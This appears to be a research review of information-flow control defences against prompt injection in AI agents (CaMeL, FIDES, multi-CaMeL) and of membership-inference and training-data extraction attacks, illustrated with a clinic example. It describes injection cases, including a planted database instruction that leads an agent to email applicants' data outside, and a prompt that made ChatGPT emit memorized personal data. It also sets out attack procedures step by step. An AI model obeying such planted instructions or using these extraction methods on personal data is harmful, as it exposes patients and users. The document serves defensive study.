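IFC attaches a label to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, use the set of people allowed to read the data as its label in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read *z*:

*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*y*)

Suppose the clinic's staff, the surgeon and the surgeon's booking desk may all read the patient's phone number, but only the staff and the surgeon may read her diagnosis. A referral letter containing both gets the shorter list of permitted readers. Before any tool call sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R*, the software checks that *R* ⊆ *L*(*d*), meaning that every recipient is on the data's list. So the letter can go to the surgeon but not to the booking desk.

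A second label records whether data is trusted. Anything computed from an untrusted web page is untrusted, even if trusted data also went into it. To defend against prompt injection, the software can then refuse an important action, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases the two labels as questions: "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

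### Noninterference in a three-step agent

The strongest guarantee IFC can give is noninterference. A system has it if changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an uncleared observer sees. A toy version of the booking assistant shows why labels can achieve this:

1. The agent reads the phone number, which the booking desk may see, and the diagnosis, which it may not.
2. It writes a contact line from the phone number alone and a summary from both.
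3. It tries to send each text to the booking desk, and the software checks the labels.

If the agent runs once for a patient with depression and once for a patient with asthma who has the same phone number, the labels in step 1 are the same both times, because they depend on the type of data and not on its content. In step 2 the contact lines are identical, because everything used to write them is the same in both runs. The summaries differ, but both carry the diagnosis's label. Step 3 checks only labels, so in both runs it sends the contact line and blocks the summary. The booking desk receives the same contact line each time, so it can't tell the patients apart.

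The same argument works for any number of steps, because whatever the desk may read comes only from other data it may read, and that data is identical in both runs.

Noninterference fails if the agent makes a decision based on the secret. Suppose the agent requests a longer appointment whenever the patient has depression. The desk receives the number 45 instead of 30, and although neither number was copied from the diagnosis, the agent used the diagnosis to choose between them. To keep noninterference, the software has to label everything the agent does inside such a branch as if it contained the diagnosis.

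The branch the agent doesn't take also matters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the clinic. A program starts with two public flags, A and B, both set to "yes". If the patient has depression, it sets A to "no". If A is still "yes", it sets B to "no". Finally, if B is "yes", it emails an outsider.

For a patient with depression, A becomes "no" and is labeled secret. The program then skips the next instruction, so B stays "yes" and public, and the email goes out. For any other patient, B becomes "no" and no email goes out. The outsider learns the diagnosis from a flag that the tracker labels public. A sound tracker stops the program before it changes a public flag inside a secret branch.

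Stopping can reveal something, since the outsider may notice that nothing arrived. Most guarantees accept this small leak. Language models also choose words partly at random, so the guarantee has to compare the probabilities of outcomes. Garby and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a small programming language for agents, including agents that write and run their own code. If all runs finish, each visible outcome has the same probability whatever the secret is. If some runs stop early, the probabilities under two different secrets can differ by at most the average of the two chances of stopping. For example, if the chance of stopping is 2% for one patient and 4% for another, the limit is 3 percentage points. They checked the proof by computer, and the program they verified is the one that calls the model.

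### Keeping secrets out of the planner's window

Labels are less precise when a language model does the computing. The model processes its whole context window as one stream, so the software can't determine which parts shaped a given sentence. The safe rule is to give every output the combined label of everything in the window. Once the assistant has read the diagnosis, the rule blocks it from sending even "Is Tuesday free?" to the booking desk.

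*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the state in which every piece of data carries every label, so tracking the labels is no longer useful. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known information-flow control systems for agents, avoid this by keeping restricted data out of the context window of the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and others, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which uses two models and a program interpreter (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data, and writes a short Python program for the whole task. The interpreter runs the program and stores the results of tool calls in variables whose values the privileged model never sees. If the task requires reading a text, the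 program passes it to a quarantined model that has no tools. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check where the arguments came from and whether the policy allows them to be sent to that recipient.

For the knee appointment, the program might fetch the record, ask the quarantined model for the contact details and fill in the form. A malicious line on the surgeon's web page could corrupt one of those values, but it couldn't add a step that emails the record to a stranger, because the program is fixed. If the quarantined model adds the depression to the form, only the policy check on the arguments can stop it.

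Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on it. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59.

Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policy checks separately on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, since superseded, CaMeL completed 67% of attempts without the checks and 38% with them. The checks made almost no difference to the attacks: one of 240 succeeded without them and none of 231 with them. The fixed program already stops most of what AgentDojo tests, and the benchmark barely covers accidental oversharing. The checks are still worth having because they are the protection that matters in the knee patient's case.

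Their own agent, Randori, completed 75% of attempts with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. But Randori applies only some of CaMeL's policies, so looser rules may explain part of its advantage.

### What happens when agents pass data to each other

CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a coworker. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. The coordinator then included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator's requests as coming from its user, so it obeyed the instruction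 by also emailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

They also proved that in any system where a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use one result in a later request, some user request will let that data steer another agent.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One holds instructions, which may not depend on any tool output, and the other holds data with its labels attached. The clinic's insurance agent would receive the patient's record with a list of the people who may read it, instead of plain text that doesn't show where it came from.

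| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 949 attacked tasks. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. The strongest models seem to cope better with having to write the whole program before they see any data. All of these agents ran without data policies, so the results cover only hijacked agents, not careless ones.

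### FIDES

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the planning model work step by step. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context window has, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but then the context window takes on the stricter label and the software blocks some later tool calls.

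In Costa and colleagues' account of FIDES, ordinary code checks the labels before every tool call. The language model chooses which variables to open, but it can't change their labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* states that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES, which doesn't fit that account.

With GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, 152 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

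| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovers part of the task performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

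Costa and colleagues got the zero in the attack results with labels that were right by construction, because they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real clinic would have to guess where attacks might come from.

FIDES also guarantees a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. This covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions, so FIDES would allow the 45-minute appointment. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property deliberately. They argue that full noninterference would in effect ban every call that an outsider can observe once the agent has read a secret.

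### Would these systems have protected the knee patient?

The guarantee depends on the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES and lets a tool send data out if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if the agent decided to send it without influence from untrusted sources. The second condition assumes that an agent nobody has tampered with sends data on purpose.

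The booking assistant is a counterexample. Nobody attacked it, and the clinic's own records count as trusted, so the second condition would allow its call even with the depression mentioned in the free-text box. To prevent this, the clinic would have to enforce the first condition on every outgoing message and list who may read each field in its records.

FIDES has another exception, which is riskier for privacy than for prompt injection. Its policies can let through very short outputs, such as a yes or no from the quarantined model, because one bit is too small to carry a malicious instruction. But one bit can reveal whether a patient has depression, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one diagnosis from a list of 1,000. Costa and colleagues didn't use the exception in their tests.

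### Approvals, labels and running costs

When a check blocks a legitimate action, someone has to approve an exception. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often this happens. Their agent, Prudentia, is given the policies and tries to plan actions that comply with them. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data once, instead of approving every action that follows from it, so an emailed to-do list with ten items requires one endorsement rather than ten approvals.

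| Agent (o3-mini, since superseded) | AgentDojo tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Label checks therefore save work compared with an agent that always asks for approval. The count assumes that people approve harmless requests and reject attacks, which is optimistic. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users click through prompts without reading them.

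Prudentia has no equivalent way to release secret data in bulk. Its designers left this out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Instead, a person has to approve each call. That seems right for the clinic, where a diagnosis belongs in the referral letter but not in the booking form.

These guarantees depend on correct labels. *SPA* (2026), which extends IFC to agents that persist across many requests, notes that systems with detailed rules for each tool depend on people writing every rule correctly and completely. If the clinic forgets to restrict the diagnosis field, the software will enforce the wrong policy exactly as written. *APPA* (2026) helps somewhat with tools that nobody has labelled yet by marking their output as unresolved and allowing an action only if it would also be allowed once someone supplies the missing labels.

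Several designs would spare developers from building the checks into each agent. Ntousakis (2026), in the Brown University thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, puts the checks in a gateway that intercepts every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Summers, Mohammed and Wu argue in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that data systems should enforce flow rules themselves, just as databases came to enforce access control.

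Token use varies widely between designs. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style design uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and a FIDES-style design uses 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-style figure is higher because the planning model rereads the full history at every step.

### Does only information-flow control cover the hardest leaks?

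Lahjouji and Colaco's survey maps nine kinds of control against six kinds of disclosure. The controls include access control, information-flow control (IFC), differential privacy, redaction, human approval and auditing. The disclosures range from a secret stated in an answer to data sent for a purpose the person never agreed to. They rate access control as mature and IFC as still emerging. They assume observers who are curious but follow the rules, so a control that looks adequate in their map may fail against a hostile agent.

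They conclude that only information-flow control (IFC) covers both of the least protected disclosures, and that a builder who can adopt just one advanced control should choose it. The two disclosures are compositional leakage, in which several individually harmless releases reveal something together, and inference across sessions. In their table, several other controls get at least partial credit for both, so the claim makes sense only if "covers" means more than partial help.

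IFC has an advantage over DP when someone asks repeated questions. A DP system loses some privacy with each answer, whereas under strict noninterference the answers an uncleared person gets don't depend on the secret, however many questions they ask. IFC can also protect the assistant's memory if the software saves each note's label with its text. The remark about medication would then stay out of a later session with someone who isn't allowed to read it. Access control can do this too when each note belongs to one patient. Labels help most with notes that mix several sources, because the software has already worked out who may read the mixture.

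Compositional leakage, in which permitted facts together reveal a secret, is harder to prevent. Suppose the surgeon's booking desk may see that the patient visits the clinic on Tuesdays at two, and may also see the clinic's room schedule, which lists the depression group at that time. Together, the two facts reveal the diagnosis. IFC allows this because it combines labels by intersecting their lists of readers, and the booking desk is on both lists. To prevent the leak, someone has to foresee the inference and restrict one of the facts in advance.

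The same limit applies to published statistics. If the clinic publishes the number of patients with depression each week, and one new patient joined this week, comparing this week's count with last week's can reveal whether that patient has depression. Strict IFC would block both counts because they come from secret records. If a manager approves their release, the labels no longer restrict them, and IFC doesn't track what they reveal together, whereas differential privacy tracks this with a privacy budget.

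The claim therefore holds for secrets that move through the agent's own steps, provided the labels are complete and nobody makes exceptions, but not for conclusions an observer draws from permitted facts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding IFC on top of least-privilege access control, and the clinic example shows why that order makes sense. A rule that keeps the diagnosis away from booking tasks would have prevented the leak without any labels, while the doctor's referral letter needs both access control and IFC.

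## Tests of whether a record was in the training data

Neither access control nor information flow control (IFC) can filter the information in a model's weights, and without differential privacy there is no proven limit on what the weights can reveal. The usual way to measure this leakage is to attack the model. The most basic attack is membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data.

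### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the loss at that position is −log *p*, and the loss on the whole text is the average over all positions. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that any text with a loss below it was in the training set.

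But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. "Routine review, no concerns" would have a low loss in almost any model trained on medical notes. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the loss threshold attack on an image classifier, and the attack's guesses were right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where an attacker would be most confident, only 48% were members. The attack therefore couldn't identify members with any confidence, although it could recognise non-members.

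They therefore developed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each text by its own standard:

1. The attacker gathers data like the training data and trains many reference models, half of them with the target text and half without it.
2. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on the text and fits one bell curve to the losses from each half. Call the curves *p*_in and *p*_out.
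3. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the text, *ℓ*, and computes the ratio Λ = *p*_in(*ℓ*) / *p*_out(*ℓ*).
4. If Λ is large, the attacker guesses that the text was a member.

Suppose a routine note has an average loss of 1.00 in models trained with it and 1.02 in models trained without it. For the knee patient's more unusual note, the averages are 2.0 and 2.3. All four curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the clinic's model has a loss of 1.00 on the routine note and 2.0 on the knee patient's, the likelihood ratios are about 1.02 and 90. A loss threshold would rate the routine note as the likelier member, although its loss is almost equally likely whether or not the note was in the training data.

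### Why average success is a poor measure of privacy

Each threshold an attacker sets gives a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR). The area under the curve (AUC) of TPR plotted against FPR combines all the thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

More than half of the area under the ROC curve typically comes from thresholds with a false-positive rate above 50%, where a claim that someone's record was in the training data would be worthless. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but B is useless, while A completely exposes the people it identifies.

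Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that false-positive rate, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in their image test, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack. The gain was much smaller on a small GPT-2 language model trained on Wikipedia text, where LiRA found 1.4% and the best earlier attack found 1.1%.

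### LiRA on pretrained language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute for language models because the attacker has to train so many of them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA by training more than 4,000 models of the GPT-2 type, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. The largest reference models were trained on over 20 billion tokens. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

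The main test used models trained in the usual way, on about 20 tokens per parameter and with a single pass through the data. Each attack used 128 reference models.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every attack did better than guessing, but none reached an AUC of 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. AUC didn't rise steadily with model size, but among models trained on the same amount of text, the larger ones were easier to attack.

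Hayes and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for attacks that need less compute. This is reasonable but unproven, because someone may find a better signal than the loss. An outsider can't train 128 copies of a current commercial model. All the models in the study are also far smaller than those that run today's agents.

### Tests that measured the wrong difference

Some earlier attacks on much larger models had a reported AUC of around 0.8. Many of those tests used old texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2023. A simple classifier can separate the two groups by looking for mentions of recent events, without using the model. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues note that such "blind" methods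 can do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the problem in their own tests. Their attack gives a model the opening of a text, collects several continuations and counts how much of the real ending they contain. It reached an AUC of 0.64 on WikiMIA with GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles, so the texts match in topic but still differ in date.

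Commercial models are especially hard to test because their developers don't publish the training data, so researchers have to infer which texts were in it. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) attacked GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all since superseded, using only the models' text output. On average, the attack detected 42% of presumed members at a 5% false positive rate. That would be a serious leak if the presumed members and non-members were otherwise alike, but it is weaker evidence than a lower figure from a model with known training data.

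### A coin toss for every document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the flaw by assigning membership at random. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data, the order in which the model saw them and many intermediate versions of the weights. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and how well the model already predicted them, then chose one at random to insert into the training data.

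They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pre-training, with the inserted documents replacing 0.135% of the original tokens. The reference model came from the institute's own run, which started from the same point and used the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of new documents. The model was trained once on one document from each pair. In 85.4% of pairs, that document's predictability increased more than its partner's, so training on a document even once has a measurable effect. How well an attacker could use this effect depended on the reference model.

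| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | at most 0.566 |
| Published weights from before the final stage | 0.603 |
| A rerun of the stage with the data in another order | 0.745 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 |

Even with the last of these, which no real attacker would have, the standard score identified only 3.8% of training-set members at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting each document's score for the noise in that document raised the figure to 8.8%.

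The effect of training on a document once varied too much between documents for a single threshold to work well. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the standard score identified 52% of the Stack Exchange posts in the training data but only 5.5% of the full scientific papers. Short, formulaic texts can therefore be quite vulnerable to this test if the attacker has similar texts from outside the training data for comparison.

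The share of flagged documents that were actually in the training data also depends on how common members are among the documents tested. At a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, 79% of flagged documents are members if half of the tested documents were in the training data. If only 0.2% were, over 99% of the flagged documents are false positives.

Repetition made individual papers much easier to identify. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough, since each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs. Still, they show the kind of growth in a real model that the group-privacy rule allows in theory.

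A test can also pool several documents from one source. Pooling ten raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.949, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. The suspected documents must be compared with unseen documents of the same kind. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted into the training data also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 such papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

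### Why fine-tuning on private records is riskier

Pre-training mixes each document with billions of others, and training continues on different text afterwards. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end, because later training overwrote it. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand notes usually repeats each note several times and stops soon afterwards. Each pass further lowers the loss on those notes, and little other text follows to overwrite the change.

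Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repetition while holding the total amount of training constant. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on its whole dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while the same type of model trained twice on half the data gave 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. But the extra passes didn't improve detection at the lowest FPRs, so a higher AUC didn't always mean that an attacker could confidently identify more people.

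Fine-tuning also gives the attacker a reference model. If the clinic started from a public model, anyone can download that model, which was not trained on the notes, and compare the two models' losses on the same text. The basic version of this attack averages the difference over the whole text. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, found that a few tokens dominate that average. In the clinic's notes, these might be the names of common drugs, which the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the public model does in every note, including notes that were not in its training data.

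Their attack instead slides windows of 2 to 40 tokens across the text. Each window counts as a vote for membership if the fine-tuned model's total loss on it is lower than the original model's. The score is the share of windows that count as votes, averaged over the window sizes. A single extreme token can therefore change only a few votes, which isn't enough to decide the result.

In their main set-up, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model for three passes over 10,000 texts, then tested it on those texts and 10,000 others from the same source. The next table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy, an educational website.

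| Fine-tuned model | Average over the whole text | Window-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5% | 46.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.6% | 56.6% |

All four models are old, but that is little reason to think newer ones are safer. Within the Pythia family, the attack performed close to guessing at 160 million parameters and was much stronger on larger models.

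Medical text is vulnerable too. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports another attack on a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B model. At the same 1% FPR, the attack identified 17.2% of members in a healthcare dataset and 32.6% in a set of medical instructions. A classifier based only on which words each text contained identified 0.8% and 1.4%, no better than chance, so an obvious difference between members and non-members can't explain the result.

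### The knee patient's note

Suppose the clinic fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 notes, and the window-based attack worked as well on them as on the lessons. An attacker who tested those notes together with 10,000 others would flag 4,670 members and 100 non-members. If the attacker instead tested 100,000 notes of which 1,000 were members, the attack would flag about 467 members and 990 non-members.

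Real notes might be harder to identify because many are short. When Chen and colleagues cut their texts from 512 tokens to 64, the true positive rate on Pythia fell from 13.5% to 1.9%. But if a patient has twenty notes, an attacker can combine the evidence from all of them, and the OLMo 2 results suggest that this could help a great deal.

The attacker also needs token probabilities, which both LiRA and the window-based attack use. A receptionist who sees only the assistant's answers doesn't have them. Someone with a copy of the weights can compute them, and some model servers return them on request.

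An attacker who already has the complete note has little left to learn about the patient's health. Testing a guess could do more harm. For example, the attacker might write two versions of a plausible note, one mentioning depression and the other asthma, and compare their scores. It is unclear whether this would work. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrases of training examples revealed as much as the originals, but neither revealed much in its test.

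### When the attack fails

Nemecek and colleagues attacked Llemr, a question-answering model that its developers had fine-tuned on de-identified hospital records. A loss threshold, used without a reference model, reached an AUC of 0.54 and identified 1.46% of members at a 1% FPR, barely above chance. On the Pythia model in the Khan Academy test, a loss threshold likewise identified only 1.7% of members, while the window-based attack identified 14.6% in the main run. The Llemr model may therefore leak little, or the attack may have been too weak to detect the leak.

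Tests of defences have the same problem. Chen and colleagues ran the window-based attack on Pythia after several kinds of protective fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | TPR at 1% FPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 7.8% | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 1.9% | 4.77 |
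| LoRA: a small adapter with 0.09% as many weights | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| SOFT: paraphrasing influential training texts | 1.2% | 3.48 |

SOFT appears to do better on both measures, but the figures for LoRA and SOFT hold only for the attack tested. An attacker who suspected paraphrasing could test paraphrases as well as the original notes. By definition, differential privacy at ε = 1 keeps every possible attack below about 2.7%.

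Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five defences for image classifiers that had no formal guarantees. They adapted the attack to each defence and aimed it at the most exposed training examples. They found leaks about ten times as large as earlier evaluations had suggested. DP-SGD protected privacy better than all five at similar accuracy, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

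Averaging over many records can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Aerni and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd defence that reveals whether one specific record was in the training set and nothing about any other. In a test on 10,000 records, the true positive rate (TPR) would exceed the false positive rate (FPR) by at most 0.01 percentage points. Testing more records would make the defence look even safer, although it would still fully expose that one record.

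They recommend measuring the leak on canaries, which are planted records that resemble the most vulnerable real ones. The clinic could write invented notes about patients with very unusual histories, include a random half of them in the fine-tuning data and run the attack only on the invented notes. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that the clinic could also train reference models for LiRA. If the attack identified the notes that were included, real patients with equally unusual histories would be exposed too, even if the average leak across all records looked small. If it identified none, a stronger attack might still succeed.

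## Tests of whether training data can be extracted

A membership attack on the knee patient's note works only for someone who already has the note. Extraction is worse for her, because someone who knew only her name might get the model to output the note.

### The standard test and its history

The usual test prompts a model with 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The model always takes the most probable next token. Google ran a version of this test on VaultGemma. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, call the usual test the most common procedure in research and in companies' reports on new models. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* found that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training data, a public collection called the Pile.

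In the first large extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), the researchers didn't have the training data, so they generated a large number of texts with GPT-2 and looked for signs of memorization. They searched for texts to which GPT-2 assigned a far higher probability than a simple measure would suggest, such as how much a file-compression program could shrink them. They picked 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Sixteen of those included the contact details of private individuals, and one included the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document.

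The study also showed that how much memorized text a model reproduces depends on the prompt. GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159" and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". If a prompt fails to extract a passage, that is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

Those 604 texts were a tiny part of GPT-2's training data, but the standard test suggested that models memorize around 1% of theirs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated this gap in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They call a passage "discoverable" if the model completes it when prompted with the preceding text from the training data, and "extractable" if an attacker without the training data can find a prompt that produces it.

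Researchers prompted nine open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each and searched the training data for matches. Depending on the model, between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different such strings. An earlier extraction attack had probably worked much better than anyone could verify at the time.

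The researchers chose the 50-token minimum by comparing a large training set with news articles written after the set was created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

The researchers also attacked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since replaced. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output was text copied from the training data. A prompt that pushed the model out of its chat style raised the rate about 150-fold, and $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorized passages. Of the outputs the researchers checked for personal information, 16.9% contained real personal details from the training data. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

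Nasr and colleagues ran a version of the standard test on the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already produced all of them. A chat model's low score on the standard test may therefore be weak evidence that its training data can't be extracted.

### Comparison with text the model never saw

The standard test can also overestimate memorization, because a model can complete predictable text without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match is evidence of memorization only if the model reproduces training text more readily than similar text that was not in its training data.

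One extraction test used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The test included 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from Wikipedia entries dated after that data ended. For each passage, the model received 50 tokens and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
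| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token endings, the rate at which the model correctly completes passages it didn't see in training is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. That share of the hits is therefore no evidence of memorization, though the comparison doesn't show which hits those are. With 50-token endings, the problem nearly disappears. The rate on unseen passages is 0.04%, which comes from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to overlap with the training data.

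The same method can test a single passage. The researchers calculate the probability that the model would produce the exact ending, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They do the same for *N* unseen passages and compute

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If 4 of 5,000 unseen passages score at least as high as the passage under test, *p* is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A researcher who claims memorization only when *p* is at most 0.1% will wrongly claim it for at most 0.1% of unseen passages, on average. As in membership tests, the unseen passages must be of the same kind as the tested ones. The clinic could ensure this by leaving a random selection of its notes out of the fine-tuning data.

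Using probabilities also shows that long endings provide more evidence of memorization than short ones. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, 2.64% of the 50-token endings showed memorization, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token endings. Short endings are so often predictable without memorization that even a high probability is weak evidence of it.

These details have begun to matter in court. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a study that reported that fine-tuned models had memorized some books almost entirely. The study counted five-word matches, whereas the usual 50 tokens is about 37 words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. It also generated roughly 100 times as much text as each book contains. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective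 plaintiffs asked about using the study as evidence.

### Memorized text that no one could sample

A model can give a passage from its training data a much higher probability than it would give unseen text, and still almost never produce it. For example, if a model gives each correct token of a 50-token ending a probability of 0.38, which is high for a single token, the probability of the whole ending is 0.38⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²¹.

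Cooper and colleagues found many such passages in books. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, to score overlapping 50-token stretches of *The Da Vinci Code* and of a recent book by the same author that the model couldn't have seen. After they removed quotations from older works, no stretch of the unseen book scored above about 10⁻²¹. By that standard, Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. It had memorized almost none of another book, *Killer Instinct*.

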